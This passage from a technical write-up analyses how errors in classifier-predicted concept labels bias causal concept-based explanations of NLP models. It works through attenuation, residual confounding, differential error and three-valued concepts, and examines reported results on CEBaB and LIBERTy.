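One way to use the probabilities is to calculate the estimate for each possible label and average the results, weighted by each label's probability. In the example, suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.4 to good service, the true value, and 0.6 to bad service. The hard label is wrong, and Approx returns 0.35 instead of the correct 0.55. The weighted average is closer, at 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.43. If the probabilities are swapped, the hard label is right and gives 0.55, while the average gives 0.47. Averaging therefore makes the estimate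 worse on reviews where the hard label is correct.

The trade-off is sharper for the factual value in the version of Wu and colleagues. Suppose a review complains about the food, and the correct estimate is 0.55. If the classifier gives good food a probability of 0.7, the hard label produces an estimate of 0 and averaging produces 0.16. If the probability is 0.3, the hard label produces 0.55 and averaging produces 0.38. Over many reviews, averaging gives the lowest mean squared error possible from these probabilities alone if they are *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the reviews given a 70% chance of good food really have it.

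If a regression was fitted to hard labels, entering the probability directly in place of the 0 or 1 can give an estimate outside the range of possible answers. In the example, if the probability of good service is 0.6, the log-odds rise from −1.1 to 1.9 and the estimated effect is 0.62, but the effect is 0.55 with good service and 0.61 with bad service. The estimate is too high because entering 0.6 describes a review with service partway between bad and good, which falls on a steeper part of the curve here, even though service can only be good or bad.

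A classifier's loss usually measures how far its probabilities can be trusted, which is a separate matter from its accuracy. The loss is low when the probability of the correct value is high, and it penalises confident mistakes heavily. A second classifier from the related series, Hugging Face's *bert-base-uncased.CEBaB_confounding.uniform.absa.5-class.seed_44*, has an accuracy of 0.883 and a loss of 0.418, while its GPT-2 counterpart has an accuracy of 0.865 and a loss of 0.382. If both were evaluated on the same texts with the standard loss, the BERT classifier is right more often but tends to be more confident when it is wrong. That would make it the better choice for an explanation method that uses hard labels, but possibly the worse one for a method that uses probabilities.

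## How does label error bias an average effect?

When many reviews have wrong labels, the resulting errors in the individual effects often don't cancel in the average, because the same kind of mistake tends to push every affected estimate in the same direction.

Social scientists met this problem when they began using text classifiers' predictions as variables in regressions. In *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018) treated such predictions as noisy measurements of a treatment, much as body mass index is a noisy measurement of obesity, and warned against analysing them as if they were true values. In one of their experiments, the treatment was whether a Yelp review was favourable, and the outcome was whether other users had flagged it as useful. When the outcome is the explained model's output, all the measurement error is in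 the concept labels.

How label errors affect an average depends on whether they are related to the outcome. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, writes the usual simplifying assumption as P(w | x, y, z) = P(w | z), where z is the true value of a variable, w is its measured value, and x and y are the other variables in the analysis. Given the true value, the other variables don't change the probability of a particular label. Statisticians call such errors *non-differential*. For food labels, the assumption means that the concept classifier mislabels complaints about the food equally often whether the explained model's output for the review is high or low.

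### Random errors in the changed concept

Take food as the changed concept, with only the values good and bad. Let m₁ be the explained model's mean output over reviews with good food, and m₀ its mean output over reviews with bad food. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of reviews labelled good whose food really is good, and the *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of reviews labelled bad whose food really is bad. With non-differential errors, the mean outputs of the two labelled groups are

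labelled good: PPV · m₁ + (1 − PPV) · m₀

labelled bad: NPV · m₀ + (1 − NPV) · m₁

Subtracting the second from the first gives the attenuation formula:

estimated difference = (PPV + NPV − 1) · (m₁ − m₀)

If PPV and NPV are both 0.9, the estimate of food's 1.90-star effect on BERT's predicted ratings falls to 0.8 × 1.90 = 1.52 stars. An error rate of 10% lowers the estimate by 20% because each group contains reviews that belong in the other, so one average falls and the other rises. If PPV and NPV add up to 1, the labels carry no information and the estimate is zero.

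The formula describes a difference between group means, which is what CONEXP calculates. If that difference includes confounding, the formula shrinks the confounding too.

Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, proved a version that accounts for a text's other relevant properties. They asked, for example, whether a polite complaint gets a faster reply, using predicted politeness in place of real politeness. If the analysis holds the other properties fixed, the same factor applies within each group of texts that share them. The estimated average effect then lies between zero and the true effect, provided that the labels are better than chance and the effect has the same sign for all texts. They tested this on Amazon music reviews with simulated clicks. A favourable review raised the probability of a click by 9.92 percentage points, and with random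 errors in 7% of the labels, the estimate was 8.25. The formula gives 8.53 if favourable and unfavourable reviews are equally common, and a moderate imbalance would explain the remaining difference.

Label error can reverse the sign of an average effect when the effect is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and the labels are more accurate for one group than the other. Suppose that mentioning low prices raises a classifier's output by 0.4 for casual restaurants and lowers it by 0.3 for expensive ones, and that reviews are split evenly between the two. The average effect is +0.05. If the price labels are perfect for expensive restaurants but have a PPV and NPV of only 0.8 for casual ones, the estimated effect for casual restaurants shrinks to 0.24, while the estimate for expensive ones stays at −0.3. The estimated average is then −0.03 instead of +0.05.

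PPV and NPV also depend on how common the concept is. Take a classifier that correctly labels 90% of the reviews that have a concept and 90% of those that don't. If half of the reviews have the concept, PPV and NPV are both 0.9. If only 100 out of 1,000 have it, the classifier finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so PPV is 0.5. NPV is 0.99, and the formula reduces an effect of 1.90 to 0.93. Pearl prefers to describe errors by the probability of each label given the true value, because he considers these rates more reliable and easier to apply to another population.

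For rare concepts, even very accurate labels can be inadequate. If 1% of reviews have a concept and the classifier is right 99.5% of the time on reviews with and without it, a third of the reviews it flags are false alarms, and the estimated effect shrinks by a third. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) cites earlier econometric work in which error rates below 1% caused substantial bias. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval without reducing the bias, so the interval becomes more likely to exclude the true effect.

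Christensen and colleagues also point out that errors in a two-valued label can't follow the textbook model, in which a measurement is the true value plus unrelated noise. If the food is good, a wrong label can only be "bad", and vice versa, so the error always depends on the true value. The attenuation formula allows for this because it uses the share of correct labels in each group.

### Wrong labels for a control concept

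The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* treats bias towards zero as the usual result of non-differential errors in an exposure, "with some exceptions". This rule concerns errors in the variable whose effect we want to know. Errors in a control concept can make that effect look larger than it is, so an effect found despite label error may not be real.

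Suppose good food and good service each add 0.3 to the explained model's output, and half of the reviews describe good food. Service is good in 80% of the reviews with good food and 20% of those with bad food. The average output then differs between these two groups by 0.3 + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.48. Comparing only reviews with the same service gives the correct effect of 0.30.

Now suppose the food labels are right but the classifier flips 10% of the service labels at random. Out of 1,000 reviews, 500 have good food. The classifier labels the service good in 370 of these and is right about 360, or 97%. Among the 500 reviews with bad food, it labels the service good in 130 and is right about 90, or 69%. Among reviews labelled as having good service, the share that really had it is therefore 28 percentage points higher when the food is good. This difference adds 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.084 to the apparent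 effect of food. The gap is the same among reviews labelled as having bad service, so the adjusted estimate is 0.384.

Service labels that are 90% accurate thus remove only about half of the confounding, reducing it from 0.18 to 0.084. The remainder is called *residual confounding*. The table shows results for other error rates, from a linear regression on food and service with a large sample.

| Service labels that are wrong | Estimated effect of food | Estimated effect of service |
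|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1% | 0.311 | 0.288 |
| 5% | 0.348 | 0.244 |
| 10% | 0.384 | 0.200 |
| 20% | 0.432 | 0.132 |
| 50% | 0.480 | 0.000 |

More data does not remove this bias because, in Pearl's terms, adjusting for a noisy measurement of a confounder leaves open the path through which the confounder links treatment and outcome. Epidemiologists have known this for decades. *Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking* quotes an older warning that "misclassification rates as low as 10%" can prevent adequate control of confounding, consistent with the example.

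In the last column of the table, food appears almost twice as important as service when 10% of the service labels are wrong, although the two have equal effects on the explained model. An explanation that ranks concepts by their effects would put food first only because the classifier labels it more accurately. The effect of service also shrinks by more than the basic attenuation formula predicts. Over all reviews, PPV and NPV for service are both 0.9, which would leave 80% of the effect. But the regression holds food fixed, so the attenuation depends on PPV and NPV within each food group. Bad service is rare among reviews with good food, so the NPV there is only 0.69, and the attenuation factor falls to 0.97 + 0.69 − 1, or about 0.67.

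Residual confounding can also create an effect where there is none. If food did not affect the explained model, the same errors in the service labels would give food an estimated effect of 0.084. If its true effect were −0.05, the estimate would be +0.034. The bias is upwards here because good service raises the output and tends to accompany good food. If good food tended to come with poor service, imperfect adjustment would understate the effect of food.

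In practice, one classifier usually predicts all the concepts, so both labels contain errors. If the classifier flips 10% of the food labels and, independently, 10% of the service labels, a linear regression estimates both effects at 0.277. Attenuation and residual confounding nearly offset each other, but only because the two true effects are equal. With a true effect of 0 for food and 0.3 for service, the estimates are 0.061 and 0.217, so the regression still attributes part of the effect of service to food.

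TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) write in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that many people wrongly believe misclassification can only make results more cautious. Random errors do have this effect in a least-squares regression with a single predictor. With several predictors, or in a nonlinear model such as logistic regression, even random errors can bias an estimate away from zero. The S-Learner tested on CEBaB is a nonlinear model with several predictors.

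### Errors related to the explained model's output

So far the errors have been non-differential, but this assumption is doubtful for concept labels. The concept classifier and the explained model read the same text, and both may be versions of BERT fine-tuned on restaurant reviews. Suppose a diner writes, "Just what I wanted, a lovely cold steak." The concept classifier may fail to detect the sarcasm and label the food positive, and the explained model may fail in the same way and predict a high rating. The label error is then *differential*, because among reviews that complain about the food, those labelled positive also have unusually high predicted ratings.

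Label error can make a concept appear to have an effect when it has none, as an invented example shows. Suppose the explained model responds only to the tone of a review, with an output of 0.8 for warm wording and 0.4 for cool wording, so food quality has no effect. Tone and food quality are unrelated, and the concept classifier mislabels food quality only when good food is described coolly or bad food is described warmly.

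| Food | Wording | Reviews | Labelled good | Labelled bad | Explained model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Warm | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Good | Cool | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Bad | Warm | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Bad | Cool | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.4 |

With correct labels, the mean output is 0.6 for both good and bad food, so the difference is zero. With label errors, however, 120 of the 200 reviews labelled good have warm wording, but only 80 of the 200 labelled bad do. The mean output is then 0.64 for all reviews labelled good and 0.56 for all those labelled bad, so the estimated effect of food is +0.08.

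PPV and NPV are both 0.9 here, as in the example that reduced 1.90 stars to 1.52. With random errors at these rates, the estimate would have been zero, because attenuation only multiplies the true effect, which is zero here. Differential error also adds a term, in this case 0.08. If food did have an effect d that added to the effect of tone, the estimate would be 0.8d + 0.08. This is too high when d is below 0.4, too low when d is above 0.4, and correct at 0.4 only by coincidence. Estimates of small effects are therefore the least trustworthy, since the added term can be larger than the effect itself.

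The tone is unrelated to the food and becomes related to the food *label* only through the classifier's mistakes, so it is not a confounder in the usual sense. Pryzant and colleagues derive the general result for an estimate that doesn't adjust for the text, and describe the bias as similar to confounding but mathematically distinct. They conclude that even highly accurate labels can give highly misleading estimates. Their attenuation result applies to an estimate that avoids this problem by adjusting for everything else in the text that affects the outcome, which in the example would mean comparing only reviews with the same tone. The S-Learner and Approx make this full adjustment only if the labelled concepts cover everything else the explained model responds to.

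Label accuracy is a poor guide to the size of this bias. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, write the bias in a regression's estimating equation as the average of each text's label error multiplied by how much switching that label would change the text's contribution to the equation. The contribution depends on the outcome, so a few errors in texts with unusual outcomes can cause more bias than many errors spread at random.

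*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulates medical records in which a drug's true effect on the log-odds of a side effect is 1.0. When an annotator flips 15% of the side-effect labels at random, the estimated effect is 0.62. Two other annotators are each right about 94% of the time. One misses side effects mostly among patients who took the drug, which gives an estimate of 0.37, and the other misses them mostly among patients who didn't, which gives 1.43. These labels describe the outcome, whereas concept labels describe the treatment, so the figures don't apply to concept explanations. The mechanism still applies, because in both settings the errors are related to the variable on the other side of the regression.

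TeBlunthuis and colleagues found errors of this kind in Perspective, a tool for detecting toxic comments. Its labels matched those of human annotators for 92% of the comments in a large collection from news sites, but it disproportionately mislabelled comments as toxic when the writers disclosed their race or ethnicity. If a researcher used these labels to study how toxicity relates to such disclosure, part of the apparent relationship would come from the classifier's errors.

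It is less clear how much concept classifiers and explained models share their errors. Egami and Shin note that some documents may be hard for every language model to annotate, which would give different models a common source of error. But Yang and Wang found that leading language models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions in two reasoning benchmarks, so even strong models don't all fail on the same items. Two versions of BERT trained on the same reviews may well share more errors than those models did on exam questions. One could check this directly in CEBaB by taking reviews with the same human food label and comparing the explained model's outputs where the concept classifier is right with its outputs where the classifier is wrong.

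Human labels may also have this problem to some extent. In *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) found that for 112 of the 312 annotated concepts in a collection of bird photographs, the photograph predicted the annotation better than the bird's species did. This could be noise, or something in the photograph's context could have influenced both the image and the annotation. Similarly, an annotator who reads a whole restaurant review could rate the food more favorably because the writer sounds cheerful.

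### Concepts with three values

When a concept has three values, as in CEBaB, a wrong label can go in two directions. For any number of values, the mean output of the reviews labelled j is a weighted average:

mean output, labelled j = Σₖ P(C = k | Ĉ = j) · mₖ

Here Ĉ is the predicted label and mₖ is the mean output for reviews whose true value is k. This reduces to the attenuation formula when there are two values, but with three, label error doesn't shrink all the comparisons by the same factor.

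BERT's reference effects are 1.00 stars for removing complaints about the food and 0.82 stars for removing praise. Suppose these are the gaps between its mean outputs for negative and unknown food, and for unknown and positive food. Suppose also that the classifier recognises every complaint but sometimes confuses praise with no mention of the food, so that 20% of the reviews it labels unknown actually praise the food and 10% of those it labels positive don't mention it.

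| Change in food | True effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to unknown | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Unknown to positive | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Negative to positive | 1.82 | 1.74 |

The effect of removing a complaint is overestimated, even though the errors are random and every negative label is correct. Some reviews labeled "unknown" contain praise, which raises the average for that group and moves it further from the average for complaints. Label error can only shrink the estimated effect of changing from negative to positive, because these two values have the lowest and highest means, and the mean of a mixture cannot fall outside that range. It can also enlarge effects that involve "unknown", and these comparisons make up 61% of CEBaB's edit pairs.

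The same pattern appears in epidemiology when researchers divide an exposure into levels. According to *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios*, confusion between levels 2 and 3 can bias their comparisons with level 1 in either direction. The estimated difference between levels 2 and 3 shrinks, unless wrong labels are more likely than right ones. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a review of studies of exposed workers, adds that overestimates are a particular risk when the confusion is between non-adjacent levels.

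In restaurant reviews, mistaking complaints for praise can even reverse an effect. Suppose the explained model's mean rating is 1.00 stars higher for reviews that don't mention the food than for complaints about the food, and 1.10 stars higher for praise than for complaints. If 20% of the reviews labelled positive are really complaints, the reviews with that label average only 0.8 × 1.10 = 0.88 stars above complaints. Adding praise to a review that doesn't mention the food then appears to lower the rating by 0.12 stars, when it actually raises it by 0.10.

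### Errors in fitting and errors at test time

All of these biases come from estimating group means or regression coefficients with wrong labels. If an explanation method learns from correct labels and receives predicted ones only at test time, its coefficients are already fixed when the errors enter, so the effect on an average is usually much smaller.

In the earlier example, food and service each add 0.3, and good service tends to accompany good food. We want the average effect of improving the food in reviews that complain about it. 10% of the service labels are wrong, and all other labels are correct. The S-Learner here uses a linear regression without interaction terms. Its training collection is the set of reviews used to fit it, and the training collection for Approx is its set of candidate matches.

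| Method | Service labels of the new reviews | Estimate, correct training labels | Estimate, 10% of training labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner | Correct | 0.300 | 0.384 |
| S-Learner | 10% wrong | 0.300 | 0.384 |
| Approx | Correct | 0.300 | 0.372 |
| Approx | 10% wrong | 0.318 | 0.384 |

Only errors in the training labels bias the S-Learner's average effect. They leave residual confounding in the food coefficient, whereas a new review's service label enters both of the predictions made for that review and cancels when they are subtracted. Approx has no coefficients, but mislabelled candidates bias its average in much the same way.

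The remaining bias of 0.018 for Approx comes from a change in the overall mix of labels. Among the reviews that complain about the food, 20% praise the service and 80% criticise it. The classifier mislabels a tenth of each group, so it labels 26% as praising the service. The matches therefore have good service 6 percentage points too often, which adds 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.018.

With correct training labels, this holds for control concepts generally, because the S-Learner's average depends only on how often each combination of labels occurs. In the earlier logistic example, better food adds 0.55 to the output when the service is good and 0.61 when it is bad. If the classifier mislabels as many good-service reviews as bad-service reviews, the errors cancel completely. If only 20% of the reviews have good service and 10% of the labels are wrong, the average moves from 0.599 to 0.595. Whether the errors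 are differential makes no difference here. ICaCE-Error still rises, because it averages distances, which cannot cancel.

Errors in the factual value of the changed concept do not cancel in this way. Suppose food is either good or bad, its effect is 1.90 stars, and the classifier misclassifies 10% of complaints about the food as praise. If an S-Learner uses these predicted factual values to estimate the effect of changing the food to good, it returns zero for each misclassified complaint. The average falls to 0.9 × 1.90 = 1.71 stars even with correct coefficients. If the regression was also trained on labels with a PPV and NPV of 0.9, its coefficient falls to 1.52 and the average to 1.37. A user who supplies the factual value avoids the test-time error, but the coefficient is still too small.

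This is a reason to prefer human labels for training, even when every new review will have predicted ones. Training on predicted labels may help a regression predict the explained model's output, but the coefficients then describe what happens when the predicted label changes, which it can do even if what the diner said about the food stays the same. On CEBaB, training the S-Learner on human labels would avoid most of the bias that the classifier introduces into average effects.

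## What have experiments found about the cost of imperfect labels?

The most direct way to measure the effect of imperfect labels is to run one explanation method twice on the same reviews, once with human labels and once with predicted ones, and compare the two ICaCE-Errors. None of the main results from CEBaB, the matching experiments of Gat and colleagues, or LIBERTy includes such a pair of runs. They compare different methods, so they allow only rough estimates of how far the error would fall with better labels. On CEBaB the estimated reduction is small, probably a few hundredths on a scale where matching with a random review scores 0.66.

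### CEBaB's scores

Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned each explained model on the exclusive training set and averaged all scores over five training runs. These are the 2022 results for BERT as a five-star classifier. The estimate in the "random" row is the difference between two random probability vectors.

| Method | Control labels at test time | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
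| Approx | Predicted | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Predicted | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | None | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | None | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | None | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | None | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | None | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random | None | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues think Approx and the S-Learner outperform CONEXP, TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM because they have access to both the direction of the change and predicted labels for the review. CONEXP has access only to the direction, and the other three have access to neither.

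The L2 column supports this only for the S-Learner. Approx is 0.01 ahead of CONEXP and TCAV there, and slightly behind INLP. It leads clearly in norm difference, so it is best at estimating the size of an effect.

L2 distance penalises noise heavily, which counts against Approx. On the LSTM, CausaLM's L2 distance and norm difference are both 0.76 and its cosine distance is 1.00, which is what a method would score if it reported almost no effect for any review. Approx had a worse L2 distance, at 0.86, and only the S-Learner, at 0.73, did better than CausaLM. A label error that shrinks an estimate towards zero may therefore add little to the L2 distance, even though it makes the explanation useless.

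### Does label access explain the ranking?

The fairest comparison in these results is between CONEXP and the S-Learner. A logistic regression on the changed concept alone would reproduce the group averages that CONEXP subtracts, so the S-Learner is roughly CONEXP with control concepts added. With five classes, the S-Learner had lower error than CONEXP for all four explained models on all three measures, by 0.06 to 0.10. Including the control concepts evidently helps, even when a classifier predicts their values.

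However, control labels contribute to this gain in two ways. In the training data, they reduce the confounding in the regression's coefficients. At test time, they place the new review on the right part of the logistic curve. Only the second effect depends on the new review's labels. For a high estimate of that effect, suppose that the whole L2 gain of about 0.08 came from test-time labels, and only in reviews whose three control labels are all correct. If each label is right 87% of the time, those are 66% of reviews. Perfect labels would then raise the gain to 0.12, so the classifier's mistakes would reduce it by 0.04. The true reduction is probably smaller, since some of the gain must come from training.

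Comparing Approx with the S-Learner suggests that factors other than labels matter, since both methods used predicted labels for the control concepts. For BERT with five classes, the S-Learner's L2 error was 0.07 lower than Approx's. When Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to distinguish only favourable from unfavourable reviews, Approx did better, with an error of 0.19 against the S-Learner's 0.31. This difference of 0.12 between methods with the same kind of label access is larger than the difference between CONEXP and the S-Learner with five classes.

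The two-class results also include a case in which control labels gave no advantage. CONEXP's cosine distance for BERT was 0.64, against 0.66 for the S-Learner and 0.75 for Approx, and the order was the same for the other three models. Having only two classes probably explains this. Any gain in one class's probability is an equal loss in the other's, so cosine distance depends only on whether the effect has the right sign. In a logistic regression without interaction terms, a concept's effect has the same sign for every review, whatever its control labels, so better labels at test time could not have improved the S-Learner's score on this measure.

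INLP's result is harder to explain by access to labels, because INLP needs no labels at test time and still had the best cosine score for BERT. Its lead over Approx (0.59 against 0.61) is within the variation between training runs, so Abraham and colleagues call it a tie. They suggest that a close connection to the original model may explain the scores, since INLP and Approx both run that model, while CausaLM trains a new one.

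INLP also matched Approx for RoBERTa (0.58 against 0.60), but it did worse for the LSTM (0.74 against 0.64) and for GPT-2 (1.00 against 0.59), where it did no better than random guesses. Even for BERT, its norm difference was worse than random. INLP's results show that, in some models, the direction of an effect can be found without test-time labels. They provide little evidence about how much a method that does use labels loses when the labels are wrong.

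### Matching with and without control labels

Gat and colleagues come closer to isolating the value of the control labels, because they compare several ways of choosing a match while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. They explained five classifiers: DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, each fine-tuned on restaurant reviews, and two sizes of Llama 2, which rated the reviews without fine-tuning. They trained their models on half of CEBaB's exclusive training set and used the other half as candidate matches.

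Every matching method chooses from reviews that already have the intervened value of the changed concept, and this concept's values are given rather than predicted. A *random match* is any review from this group. Approx also requires the match to agree with the input on the three control concepts, which fine-tuned RoBERTa models predict. The difference in error between random matches and Approx therefore measures what the predicted control labels contribute.

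The scores below are averages over the five classifiers, 24 concept changes and three distance measures. The right-hand column uses the mean effect over ten matches instead of a single match.

| How the match is chosen | Control labels at test time | One match | Ten matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Approx | Predicted | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Similar RoBERTa embedding | None | 0.59 | 0.51 |
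| Learned similarity | None | 0.52 | 0.46 |

For BERT, Approx had an L2 error of 0.81, the same as in CEBaB's original results, even though this experiment used a different set of candidates. The cosine and norm scores also agree to within 0.03, so the results are at least repeatable.

Predicted control labels reduced the error by 0.08 with a single match. Most of this reduction came from L2 distance, which fell by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.03 for cosine distance. Pretrained embeddings, which use no concept labels for the input, did almost as well as the predicted labels.

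These figures allow an estimate of how much wrong labels increase Approx's error. If, as before, all three control labels are right for 66% of reviews, and Approx does as badly as a random match on the other 34%, then its overall error of 0.58 implies an error of 0.54 on the correctly labelled reviews. Perfect labels would therefore reduce the overall error by 0.04.

The assumption about the mislabelled reviews is pessimistic. A review with one wrong label still gets a match that agrees on the other two control concepts, whereas two random CEBaB texts differ on about 1.9 of the three, based on how common each value is. If the error grows in proportion to the number of mismatched concepts, the estimated increase in error from imperfect labels falls to about 0.02. The concept models may also have mislabelled the candidates. If they did so as often as they mislabelled the inputs, and independently,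 the proportional estimate rises to 0.05 and the pessimistic one to 0.10.

All of these figures are inferred rather than measured. The 87% accuracy comes from CEBaB's concept classifiers, but Gat and colleagues trained theirs on fewer reviews. Approx also returns no estimate when it finds no match, so its average may cover a slightly different set of reviews from the average for random matching.

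Still, the estimates are small compared with other effects in the same experiment. Averaging over ten matches lowered Approx's error by 0.09. Ten random matches, chosen without any information about the control concepts, gave a lower error than one match chosen with predicted labels (0.54 against 0.58). When Gat and colleagues added the human-edited versions of the test reviews to the candidates, the error of learned matching fell from 0.52 to 0.09. This drop is partly guaranteed, because choosing the right edit gives an error of exactly zero, and no user would have such edits. But it shows that much of the error comes from the lack of a close match among several hundred reviews by other diners, which perfect labels would not fix.

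Averaging over several matches does not remove label error either. Gat and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging by treating each match's error as random noise with a mean of zero, so the variance of the average falls with more matches. This assumption fits differences in wording between diners, but not label error. If the concept model mistakes good service for bad, all ten matches will describe bad service, and their average will be wrong by the same amount as a single match. Label error therefore makes up a larger share of the error that remains after averaging.

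The worst method in the comparison, *propensity matching*, uses a concept model to estimate the probability that a text has the intervened value, then looks for a candidate with a similar probability. It scored 0.70, worse than random. In medicine, the method pairs a treated patient with an untreated one who was equally likely to receive the treatment. But the concept values of a restaurant review are usually obvious from its text. The model gives a review that complains about the food a probability close to 0 of praising it, and gives nearly every candidate that praises the food a probability close to 1. The candidate with the most similar probability will tend to be one that the model classifies wrongly or with low confidence. This is a likely explanation for the poor score, though Gat and colleagues do not test it.

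Predicting labels also takes time. Approx took 0.86 seconds to explain one review because it had to run three concept models first, while learned matching took 0.03 seconds. The difference could matter for a large collection of reviews.

### When the explained model ignores the control concepts

Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton. The models being explained predict whether a tweet supports, opposes or is neutral toward its subject, and the concepts to change are the writer's apparent age, gender and job. GPT-4 rewrote most of the tweets to suit an assigned profile, such as a teenage girl or an elderly farmer. The candidate matches for each test tweet were all about subjects other than its own, so none could agree with it on every control concept.

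One model learned from the original stance labels, which were strongly correlated with the assigned profiles, and it came to depend on them. Predicted control labels lowered its matching error from 0.78 to 0.69 with a single match. The other learned from new labels supplied by GPT-4, for which the correlation was much weaker, and here the error fell only from 0.62 to 0.61. (These are averages of the three distance measures. The published overall average for Approx, 0.66, doesn't fit the individual scores, whose mean is 0.62.)

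The difference makes sense because a control concept needs to match only to the extent that it influences the output. If a model hardly responds to the writer's job, a wrong job label does little harm, because a match with the wrong job gives nearly the same output as a match with the right one. An accuracy score for the concept classifier doesn't show how much harm its mistakes do, because that depends on which concepts it gets wrong and how strongly the explained model responds to them.

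### Replacing human labels in the training data

Gat and colleagues also directly compared predicted labels with human ones, but for training rather than at test time. Their learned matching method fine-tunes an encoder so that a review's embedding is close to those of good matches and far from those of bad ones. The good matches include texts with the same control labels as the review, and the bad ones include texts with different labels. In one version, ChatGPT supplied the concept values for the training reviews without seeing any labelled examples.

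They then made the test harder by adding misleading candidates, texts in which a language model had changed the wrong concept. Such a text closely resembles the input but differs from it on a control concept, so a method that relies on general similarity will tend to choose it. The scores are again means of the three distance measures.

| Training of the matching method | Original candidates | With misleading candidates |
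|---|---|---|
| Human concept labels | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Labels from ChatGPT | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| No examples chosen by concept label | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Replacing the human labels with ChatGPT's led to a small improvement on the original candidates, which Gat and colleagues describe as insignificant. They suggest that ChatGPT may have filled in values that were missing where annotators disagreed. This is plausible, since many CEBaB texts lack a human label for at least one concept, and a complete set of slightly wrong labels may be more useful than an accurate set with gaps.

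The result on the original candidates is weak evidence. As the bottom row shows, removing the sets of examples chosen by concept label raised the error there by only 0.01, because the method could also learn from rewritten reviews. The quality of these sets therefore can't matter much. The test with misleading candidates is more informative, because removing the sets raised the error by 0.04. The sets helped in that test, and they helped at least as much with ChatGPT's labels as with human ones.

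However, the experiment tests only the labels used for training. After training, the method compares embeddings and does not use the new review's control labels, so the table does not show what happens when those labels are wrong.

### LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues designed LIBERTy to have longer texts and more complicated relations between concepts than CEBaB. Its three datasets contain interviews between a nurse and a human resources department, posts describing symptoms on a medical forum, and personal statements from job applicants. The models being explained predict the nurse's risk of workplace violence, the patient's disease and the applicant's quality. The texts average between 311 and 351 words, and each dataset has at least eight concepts, including the one the model predicts.

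In the interviews, for example, the concepts include the nurse's age, gender, race, seniority and department, some of which influence others. Toker and colleagues based these relations on a study of nurses in Minnesota, and those in the other two datasets on medical and employment statistics. They do not claim that the equations describe the real world. The templates and invented authors make GPT-4o's texts less repetitive. The test sets contain between 932 and 1,317 pairs of texts.

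Toker and colleagues report two scores. Error distance is the mean of the L2 distance, cosine distance and norm difference, as in the averages from CEBaB above. *Order-faithfulness* is how often the method and the reference agree on which of two possible concept changes to a text raises each output probability more. Suppose moving a nurse to another department raises the predicted probability of high risk by 0.30, and changing the nurse's gender raises it by 0.10. A method that estimates 0.12 and 0.05 gets the order right for that class, even though both estimates are far too small.

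Order-faithfulness is therefore insensitive to attenuation that affects all concepts equally. It can still detect label errors that affect one concept more than another, because these errors may change which effect looks larger.

The following scores are for matching methods, averaged over five explained models. Toker and colleagues fine-tuned three of them (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5) and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

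| How the match is chosen | Interviews | Medical posts | Job applications | Mean error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx (predicted labels) | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ConVecs (predicted probabilities) | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Pretrained DeBERTa embeddings | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
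| Embeddings from a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Approx and ConVecs both use concept values predicted by fine-tuned models, although the true values are recorded. Rerunning either method with the true values would require no annotators, and the difference in error would show how much error the predictions add. The main results include only runs with predicted values.

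Comparing Approx and ConVecs gives some evidence on whether to use predicted probabilities or hard labels. Probabilities gave a lower error in the medical posts (0.44 against 0.48), but the two were within 0.01 of each other in the other datasets. The methods also search for matches differently, so this small advantage may not come from the probabilities.

Predicted labels had a larger advantage over general-purpose embeddings here than on CEBaB. In the interviews, Approx's error was 0.10 lower than that of either kind of embedding. A likely reason is the length of the texts. An embedding of a 350-word interview also reflects the nurse's hobbies, the order of the questions and other details unrelated to the concepts, whereas a concept classifier picks out the relevant values.

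More concepts, however, mean more labels to get wrong. Each change in the interviews has six control concepts. If each label is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all six are right for only 74% of texts. Even with perfect labels, 500 candidates cannot supply an exact match for every combination.

Comparing scores across explained models also indicates how much error has causes other than label mistakes. Approx had an error of 0.38 for DeBERTa and 0.53 for GPT-4o. A text's predicted concept values do not depend on the model being explained, so the label mistakes were essentially the same in both cases. The extra 0.15 must come from how GPT-4o responds to the texts. For instance, its output may depend more on details that the concepts do not cover.

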